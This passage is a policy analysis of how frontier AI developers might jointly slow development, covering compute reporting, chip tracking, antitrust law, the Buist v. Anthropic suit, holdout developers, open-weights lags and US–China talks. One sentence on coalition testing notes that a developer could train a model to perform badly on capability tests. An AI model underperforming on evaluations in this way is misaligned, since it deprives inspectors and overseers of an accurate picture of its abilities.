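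Governments can also require developers to report large training runs. President Biden ordered American developers in 2023 to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. EU law still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. These reports show a run's size and timing but little about its method. They are mainly useful for catching lies later, because a developer that reported nothing would have to explain how it had used its computing power.

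Employees are the easiest source of information to use and sometimes the only one. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. It might not protect an engineer who revealed that a company had broken a private agreement on the pace of development, since breaking the agreement need not be illegal or immediately dangerous. The members would have to close this gap with employment contracts that allow any employee to report a breach to the coalition's inspectors. Reporting to inspectors would also reduce the risk to trade secrets, because an employee who goes to a journalist may disclose much more than the breach.

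OpenAI's past shows why such a clause matters. Until May 2024, departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

### Monitoring chips

Large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, if each did useful work at 40% of its top speed of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. With cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts.

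*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives the most detailed plan for using this fact. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban is much stricter than a limit on pace, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what the chips were doing, at first in person and later through tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips.

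Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval.

Companies could adopt the tracking without the ban. Much of the information already exists, because cloud providers know how many chips they rent out. Google supplies chips to Anthropic, so it must know roughly how much of this computing power its rival uses. Inspectors who looked more closely could learn when a company was training and perhaps something about the design of its models, which is a good reason not to let rivals inspect.

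Telling what the chips are used for is much harder. To enforce Gan's common rule, someone would have to separate capability research from serving customers, and both often involve running a finished model. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which can look much like answering customers. Computing used by AI agents that do research also looks like customer use. An inspector could compare the computing time a company attributes to customers with what those customers paid for, much as a tax inspector compares a restaurant's takings with the food it bought. Free users and internal use would leave some room for cheating.

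### Better algorithms

Developers can also make models more capable with the same chips by finding better training methods. An improvement may be a few lines of code, and a researcher can carry it to another company in their head. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer under a fixed compute limit would have the equivalent of eight times its original compute after two years. If help from AI halved the interval to four months, the developer would have the equivalent of 64 times as much.

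Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit some kinds of AI research by law, as narrowly as possible, just as governments already restrict work on nuclear and chemical weapons. Companies can't pass laws, but they could agree not to pursue certain projects and let evaluators read their research plans. The evaluators would often face difficult judgements, since a method that makes models easier to train may help safety researchers as much as anyone.

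Limiting the compute for experiments would also slow the search for better methods, because researchers have to test their ideas, and a method that works on a small model often fails on a large one. But under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, a developer that cut its research compute to a quarter would still work at half its previous speed.

A coalition could also regularly test each company's strongest internal model, which would detect progress whether it came from chips, algorithms or data. However, the tests would reveal a breach only after it had happened, and their results would be as uncertain as METR's. A developer could also train a model to do badly on them.

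Automation may make research easier to check. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, then agents running on the company's chips do much of the extra work and write transcripts as they go, whereas people can develop ideas without leaving a record. Inspectors could search the transcripts for forbidden research if the company kept them all and knew where they were, but Anthropic did not meet both conditions in July.

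## Whether antitrust law allows an agreement to slow down

Two developers that trusted each other and had inspectors to check on them might still break American law by agreeing to slow down. Antitrust law protects customers by keeping companies in competition, and a joint limit on AI development would deliberately restrain it. In September Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, an official assurance that the government would not prosecute rivals for certain conversations about safety. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals over what the companies had already said in public.

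### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most business deals, so the Supreme Court decided in 1911 that the ban covers only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that at least two companies made an agreement and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

An agreement doesn't have to be written or even spoken. A petrol station can legally match a price rise across the road if it decides to do so alone, but not if the two owners agreed on the rise beforehand. Courts can infer such an agreement from behaviour. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas raise their prices. The letter named all eight recipients, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy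 without direct proof that the distributors had discussed the plan with each other, because they knew of it and took part. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court threw out a suit against telephone companies because similar behaviour alone does not suggest an agreement.

Antitrust law allows a developer to slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed pre-training. A conditional offer is riskier. Anthropic's June offer to pause if others verifiably did so was only a statement while nobody accepted it. If OpenAI had accepted, a court could have treated the offer and the reply as an agreement. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause needs firm commitments, verification and penalties to work, and that a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that the companies had an agreement.

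Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se. Rivals that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually lose, however good their reasons were. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects. The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, and the companies can answer with benefits such as a better product. The plaintiff can then reply that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefits. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, so the court's choice of test can strongly affect the outcome.

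The Justice Department and the FTC enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general and customers can sue too, and courts triple the damages. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $115 billion a year. If a jury decided that a year-long slowdown had made their products worth 5% less, the loss would be $5.75 billion and the award about $17 billion, though excluding customers abroad would reduce both. Either company might have to pay the full award, because a winning plaintiff can collect all of it from any member of a conspiracy. The Justice Department can also prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison, though it normally reserves criminal charges for price-fixing and similar cartels.

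### From sharing findings to limiting pace

Sharing safety findings carries little legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and incident reporting under the rule of reason. The danger is that companies may also learn each other's release dates and pricing plans, which would help them avoid competing. A developer may be able to guess both from access to an unreleased model. Evaluators who work inside several companies could pass on such information unintentionally, so they have another reason to tell rivals only whether a member has kept its promise.

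Courts also usually judge common standards by their effects, because buyers gain from products that are safe and work together. But companies have also used safety rules to keep competitors out. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit learned that the main American electrical code might allow plastic conduit, which they said gave off toxic fumes in a fire. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest steel producer. The Court accepted that private standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the process keeps commercial interests from biasing them. SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would therefore be easier to defend if independent members outnumbered the companies,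 as Hassabis proposed.

Enforcing a standard carries more antitrust risk than writing one. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused to approve its heater and that gas companies would not supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court held that this would be illegal per se if the manufacturer could prove it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could face a similar claim if they agreed not to carry AI models without SAFA's approval. A cloud provider that decided this alone would face much less legal risk.

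A limit on pace looks most like the agreements that courts condemn outright, because rivals would be agreeing to supply less than they could. The legal risk still depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. If the developers sign a contract with each other, a court may well find the contract illegal per se. If each signs separately with the same outside auditor, a court is more likely to apply the rule of reason, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it are not conspiring.

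OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that comes close to AGI, and to help it instead, raises the same problem. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but the rival would have to accept its help, and Felstead thinks the arrangement could count as an agreement to restrict output.

The closest American case was settled without a ruling. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The car makers had delayed a device that would have made their product less harmful, whereas an AI coalition would delay the dangerous product itself. But in both cases rivals promise not to out-innovate each other. Courts have seldom judged such promises, and the Supreme Court has said it hesitates to condemn outright arrangements that judges have little experience of, so an AI coalition could argue for the rule of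 reason.

### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider the argument that slowing down would save lives. The most damaging precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners and endanger the public.

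The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, in safety as well as price, so judges could not ask whether it was bad for a particular industry. The Court added that exempting dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the act. It relied on the decision again in 2021, in *NCAA v. Alston*, when it ruled against limits on what colleges could offer their athletes. Amodei's case for pacing is uncomfortably similar to the engineers', since he too thinks competition makes companies hurry work that could kill people.

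A coalition could answer that the Court assumed customers would compare safety along with price. A town buying a bridge wants a safe one, but a business that rents an AI agent may lose nothing if the agent attacks a stranger's computers, so competition gives developers less reward for preventing such attacks. Felstead thinks a court might treat an AI agreement more leniently because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. However, an unsafe bridge also endangers drivers who did not sign the contract for it, and legislatures usually deal with harm to outsiders through regulation.

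The coalition could also point out that the engineers banned price competition on every project, however simple. A pause would restrict competition much less if it applied only to models that had failed an agreed test and if it ended on a fixed date. These limits would help if the court was weighing effects, but the companies would still need a benefit that the court would count.

AI companies might therefore present safety as a benefit to competition itself. Sports leagues may agree on rules because they would have no game to sell without them, and AI companies could claim that a serious accident would destroy the market for everyone. That claim is hard to make for a limit on pace, because customers already spend over $100 billion a year without one. It works better for a standards body, which can give buyers information about a model that they cannot test themselves. The argument about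 outsiders is probably the coalition's best defence of a slowdown, but to accept it, a trial judge would have to depart from a rule that the Supreme Court restated five years ago.

### Legal routes

Companies can reduce the risk in several ways, but most of these do little for a limit on pace:

| Route | What it could protect | Would it cover a limit on pace? | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
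| Review letter from the Justice Department | Any plan the companies describe | Only for as long as the department keeps its view | States, customers, and later the department itself |
| Statutes on joint research and standards | Joint research and testing, and standards bodies | No | Anyone, but normally for actual damages only |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Cooperation that the government approves for national defence | Possibly | Anyone, but the companies would have a defence |
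| Petitioning government | Joint campaigns for a law | It covers asking for one | Anyone harmed by what the companies do beyond campaigning |
| The Schiff–Banks bill | Sharing information and agreeing on delays | Yes | Anyone, if the companies cannot prove their purpose |
| A law that imposes the limit | Obeying it | Yes | Hardly anyone |

When asked for a business review letter, the Justice Department can say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to answer. In 2025 Felstead suggested that developers had not asked for one because a refusal to answer would leave them less certain than before. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who also helped with the Schiff–Banks bill, adds that the process often takes months. The delay is partly the government's choice. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised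 to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to rivals that do research or testing together under a contract. If the rivals notify the government first, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The act would probably cover companies that work together to test each other's safeguards by trying to break them. It excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so it would not cover a limit on the pace of development. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow temporary pauses tied to specific dangers.

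In 2004 Congress extended this protection to standards-writing organisations that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. SAFA might qualify once its founders settle who can join. But the protection applies only to the organisation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to defend their own conduct.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President ask companies to make voluntary agreements that help national defence. Companies that follow the procedure get a legal defence against antitrust suits, including those brought by customers and states. The government used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An agreement to contain AI that can attack power grids could plausibly qualify, which makes this the most promising route under existing law. However, the attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would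 not achieve the same purpose. The government also has to sponsor the agreement, which seems unlikely for now because President Trump has rejected pacing AI development.

Rivals can also lobby together. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against the trucking industry, courts have protected joint petitions to government even when their purpose is to hurt a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore write a bill that limits the speed of AI development and campaign for it together. But they could not agree to slow down while waiting for Congress to pass it. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against defence lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take poor clients until the city raised their fees, even though the lawyers were trying to change government policy.

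In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would exempt from antitrust law agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if their only purpose is to reduce certain security risks. These include biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make such dangers more likely. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand and prove their good faith if anyone sued. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, perhaps by letting a careless developer take the lead.

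An earlier version appeared in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a June proposal for the annual defence bill. It also required notice to the FTC, and it protected the exchange of information for coordinating a delay. The July bill also protects the agreement itself. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Apparently, none of these measures had become law by early December.

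The bill would leave room for disputes. "Exclusive" means that no more than an insubstantial part of the companies' action may serve another purpose. But a leading developer that slows down along with its rivals keeps its lead, and plaintiffs could call that a commercial motive. The notices would be secret, so customers and other developers could not see what the companies had agreed. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing and dividing markets among the practices that would stay illegal, but the bill's explicit statement to that effect covers only information sharing. Price-fixing disguised as a delay would presumably fail the exclusive purpose test anyway, and Congress could easily make the bill's wording match the one-pager.

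Google supports the bill. In a statement published by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), it welcomes clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards, but does not mention slowing down. Information sharing and standards work are also the parts of the bill with the best precedent. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyberattacks from antitrust law, 20 months after the Justice Department and the FTC said the law should not prevent it. That exemption did not cover agreements to delay a product.

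### European competition law

European law may be somewhat more favorable to a safety agreement than American law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. But the article exempts an agreement that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, counting both lower electricity bills and the benefit to the environment. A pause on models that fail a safety test resembles the washing-machine agreement more than the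 diesel one. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, at the risk of a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Qualifying for the European exemption would not protect them from an American lawsuit.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* as a class action in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs think this reduces the value of paid AI subscriptions. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

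Stan found no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. The plaintiffs say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his remark that some safety talks would need a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, which the plaintiffs present as proof of intent. The next day, Chris Lehane of OpenAI disclosed the talks about a standards body. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety worries are fake, and they don't need to, because sincerity was no defense for the engineers.

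Using a request for permission as evidence of guilt could make companies less open, which would be bad for safety and competition. Cartels usually operate in secret, so a judge may be reluctant to hold it against Amodei that he raised the legal problem himself.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is showing that anyone promised anything. Amodei's essay specified no speed limit, cap on computing power or starting date, and Musk's reply was three words of approval. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because it also began with an open invitation, but the distributors in that case then did what the cinema chain asked. Anthropic released new models eight weeks after the essay. In November METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with an agreed slowdown. Subscribers who received better models on the usual schedule would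 also struggle to prove a loss.

The plaintiffs can now also cite Anthropic's later delay to pre-training, but they would have to show that it resulted from a deal rather than the company's own safety concerns. As for the talks that Lehane disclosed, courts normally judge cooperation on standards under the rule of reason. The defendants can also argue that Amodei was partly petitioning the government.

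By early December the court had apparently not ruled on whether the case could proceed, which is normal for a suit less than three months old. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs' lawyers will be able to demand internal emails and question executives under oath. They might then learn whether the companies made any private agreement.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

The government has shown little sympathy for the companies' request. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company can consistently want both, since a private agreement could fill the gap until Congress acts. But Ferguson's doubts matter because the FTC is one of the two agencies that would write any guidance.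 Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts in November whether AI companies that agree to slow down need special protection. It published the answers without names or a count, so they are closer to a discussion than a survey. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and warned that if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, companies would soon cite other social goals in court to defend their own restraints.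 That expert preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A respondent who opposed an exemption thought the leading developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe, and called for regulation in advance. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

The agencies could give such guidance in new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were working on new ones. But guidance does not bind customers or states, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. It would help most with testing and standards, where the companies already have a good case, and least with a limit on pace.

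There is evidence that antitrust law deters some useful cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. They had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. In its example, several companies might each be willing to let the government examine a new model for more than 30 days before release, but only if their rivals did the same. Their lawyers would probably advise against such an agreement because it would delay products.

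On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and the Forum's members share warnings under a written agreement. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman's decision not to wait fits that view, at least for standards. Hanley and Rao, who called the request for an exemption a ruse, are therefore largely right about sharing findings and writing standards. Their argument is weaker for a joint limit on the pace of development, for which a careful lawyer would want legal protection.

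No company needs an antitrust waiver to slow down by itself. A developer that says antitrust law prevents it from slowing down means that it will not slow down unless its rivals do too, which is a commercial judgement as much as a legal one. A developer could show that it was serious by sending the Justice Department a draft agreement with a specific limit, a named inspector and an end date, and publishing the department's reply. Apparently, none had done so by early December. Developers can also campaign together for a law that limits the pace of every frontier company, as Amodei proposed in November. They need no waiver to do this, and the law would bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement.

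## Developers outside the agreement

If Congress limited the pace of AI development, Meta and SpaceXAI would have to obey, but DeepSeek, which works in China, would not. Any agreement that isn't worldwide can have holdouts, developers that could join but don't. While the members slow down, the holdouts catch up, so the members' lead limits how long a partial coalition can last.

### How long a lead lasts

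Suppose the nearest developer outside the agreement would need *L* months at its own speed to reach the members' current level, and the members slow to a fraction *f* of that speed. The gap then shrinks by 1 − *f* months of progress each month, so the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts 6/0.5 = 12 months.

| Members' speed, compared with the holdout's | 2-month lead lasts | 4-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts |
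|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (a pause) | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| One half | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Three quarters | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but it doesn't give safety researchers any more extra time, because the time gained always equals the members' lead over the holdout. If the members lead by six months and slow to half speed, the holdout catches up in 12 months. The members make six months' progress in that time, so they gain six months. At three-quarters speed, they make 18 months' progress in the 24 months before the holdout catches up, and again gain six. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which is longer than the lead that most estimates give American developers over Chinese ones.

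Members can also speed up again before the holdout catches up. If they start with a six-month lead and speed up when it has fallen to two months, they can spend eight months at half speed, which is four months longer than the same work would take at full speed.

The formula assumes that capability is a single quantity and that the holdout's speed never changes. Copying can raise that speed. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If copying made the holdout 50% faster, the lead would last six months instead of 12. But a holdout that relies on copying has less to copy once the leaders slow down, and copying alone is unlikely to take it past them.

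Stealing a leading model's weights is a faster way to catch up. It closes most of the gap at once, although the thief still needs chips to run the model and researchers to build the next one. Publishing the weights has the same effect without theft. If one holdout publishes its best model, all the others can start from there, including many that could never have trained it themselves.

### How far behind the other developers are

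Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weights models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its estimate of about three months the previous October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in some areas, with about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October.

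Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched, on one index, an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. Both were well behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

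Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made the gap between Chinese and US models look smaller in July. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the real gap was probably wider.

These comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger internal models, so their real lead is probably longer, unless Chinese developers' internal models are as far ahead of their released ones.

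The published lags also differ from *L* in the formula, because they measure how long ago the leaders had the followers' current score. If the leaders have been moving twice as fast as the followers, a four-month lag means the followers would need eight months at their own pace to reach the leaders' current level. METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. If Chinese developers have not sped up, Anthropic could return to its old pace without losing ground to them. But Chinese developers can use AI in their research too, and there is apparently no comparable study of a Chinese company.

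The first holdout to catch up may well be American. Meta and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord, but it doesn't limit their speed. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many months behind they are, and neither is short of computing power. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre and Meta's Prometheus as the fourth largest by electrical power. If one of them was two months behind and stayed outside the agreement, the other American companies could keep to half speed for only four months before it caught up, whatever China did.

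### How open weights limit an agreement

How far open-weights models lag behind the most capable models matters more for an agreement on safeguards than which developer leads. A coalition can use classifiers to restrict access to dangerous abilities, but only until someone releases an open-weights model with the same abilities.

In October Epoch AI tested what attackers could do with GLM-5.3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. By Epoch AI's measure, its cyber abilities were six or seven months behind those of the best closed models.

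At the current lag, a coalition that restricts access to a new hacking ability therefore gives defenders about half a year to repair their software. This time is useful, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a period well. But defenders need this time again with each new generation of models, and a slowdown by the leaders would not delay the open-weights models that are already catching up with the current generation.

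### China's computing power

China's main disadvantage is its supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, in an estimate dated 6 November, gives Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2 is the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

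The gap between Horinger and the world's largest site is likely to widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 1.7 times its present size. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site's capacity would more than quadruple by early 2028, and Horinger would have about 2% as much.

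However, one site doesn't show how much computing power a whole country has. Chinese companies also use foreign cloud services and smuggled chips, which makes China's total hard to estimate.

Even Horinger could train a very large model. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, it could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about five weeks. Fewer chips mainly mean fewer experiments, fewer customers and fewer AI agents working on research. The shortage of agents will matter more as AI does more of AI development.

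DeepSeek has begun to replace Nvidia's chips for serving customers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

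Developers outside the agreement may not need Western chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Running models for customers on Huawei's chips also frees a developer's Nvidia chips for training.

Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to match Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is a scarce component of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

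### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

If American companies alone paused for a long time, Chinese developers would probably catch up. Based on the lags Epoch AI has published, this would take four to seven months. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months. In June, Anthropic also said that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Anthropic Calls For Slowdown In Global AI Development*.

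The objection is much weaker against a short, partial slowdown. If American companies moved at half the Chinese developers' speed, the same lead would last eight to 14 months. Six months at that pace would shorten the lead by three months and leave them in front, though by only one month if they started four months ahead. ABC News quotes Amodei as saying that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage.

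Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei used his September essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. In November he still wanted to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the restrictions work, they give the coalition more time but reduce China's incentive to join it.

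People who make the objection seldom say what China would gain from a small lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in one model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also decide wars. That is a good question about a lead in general ability, but a few months' lead in hacking is more worrying because an attacker could use it immediately against unpatched systems.

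In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears and might lose it. These points favour approaching China early, but they do not make a long pause by the United States alone safe, because China's intentions could change and American companies would need months to regain a lead they had given up.

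### What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

Trump objected to the slowdown as soon as the companies proposed it. He told journalists in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising dangers that would not happen (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). He then called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

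China's commerce ministry took the same plan as proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". In the state-run *Global Times*, the policy observer Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

Trump disliked the slowdown and Beijing disliked the chip controls, so each government thought the plan would help the other. Compromise is difficult because easing the controls to satisfy Beijing would strengthen Trump's complaint that a slowdown helps China.

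Less than two weeks later, at a summit in Washington, the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two statements give almost the same terms, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

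On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

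These steps fall short of most of what Amodei proposes. Even the agreement he thinks would be easiest to reach with authoritarian governments would ban a few dangerous uses, while the incident channel bans none. Exchanging test methods would help with shared testing before release, which he thinks would be harder to agree on, but wouldn't oblige either country to test anything.

Amodei compares his hardest proposal, a speed limit on self-improving AI, to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Satellites could count missile silos, but an inspector would have to look inside a company to judge how fast its research was going. METR did this at Anthropic with the company's help, and its estimate was still very uncertain. Neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors that much access soon.

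### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Besides the limits on training and chips, their plan covers how to deal with countries that stay outside the agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council governing the agreement, and each would use its own intelligence services to check on the other. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions on those that refused to join.

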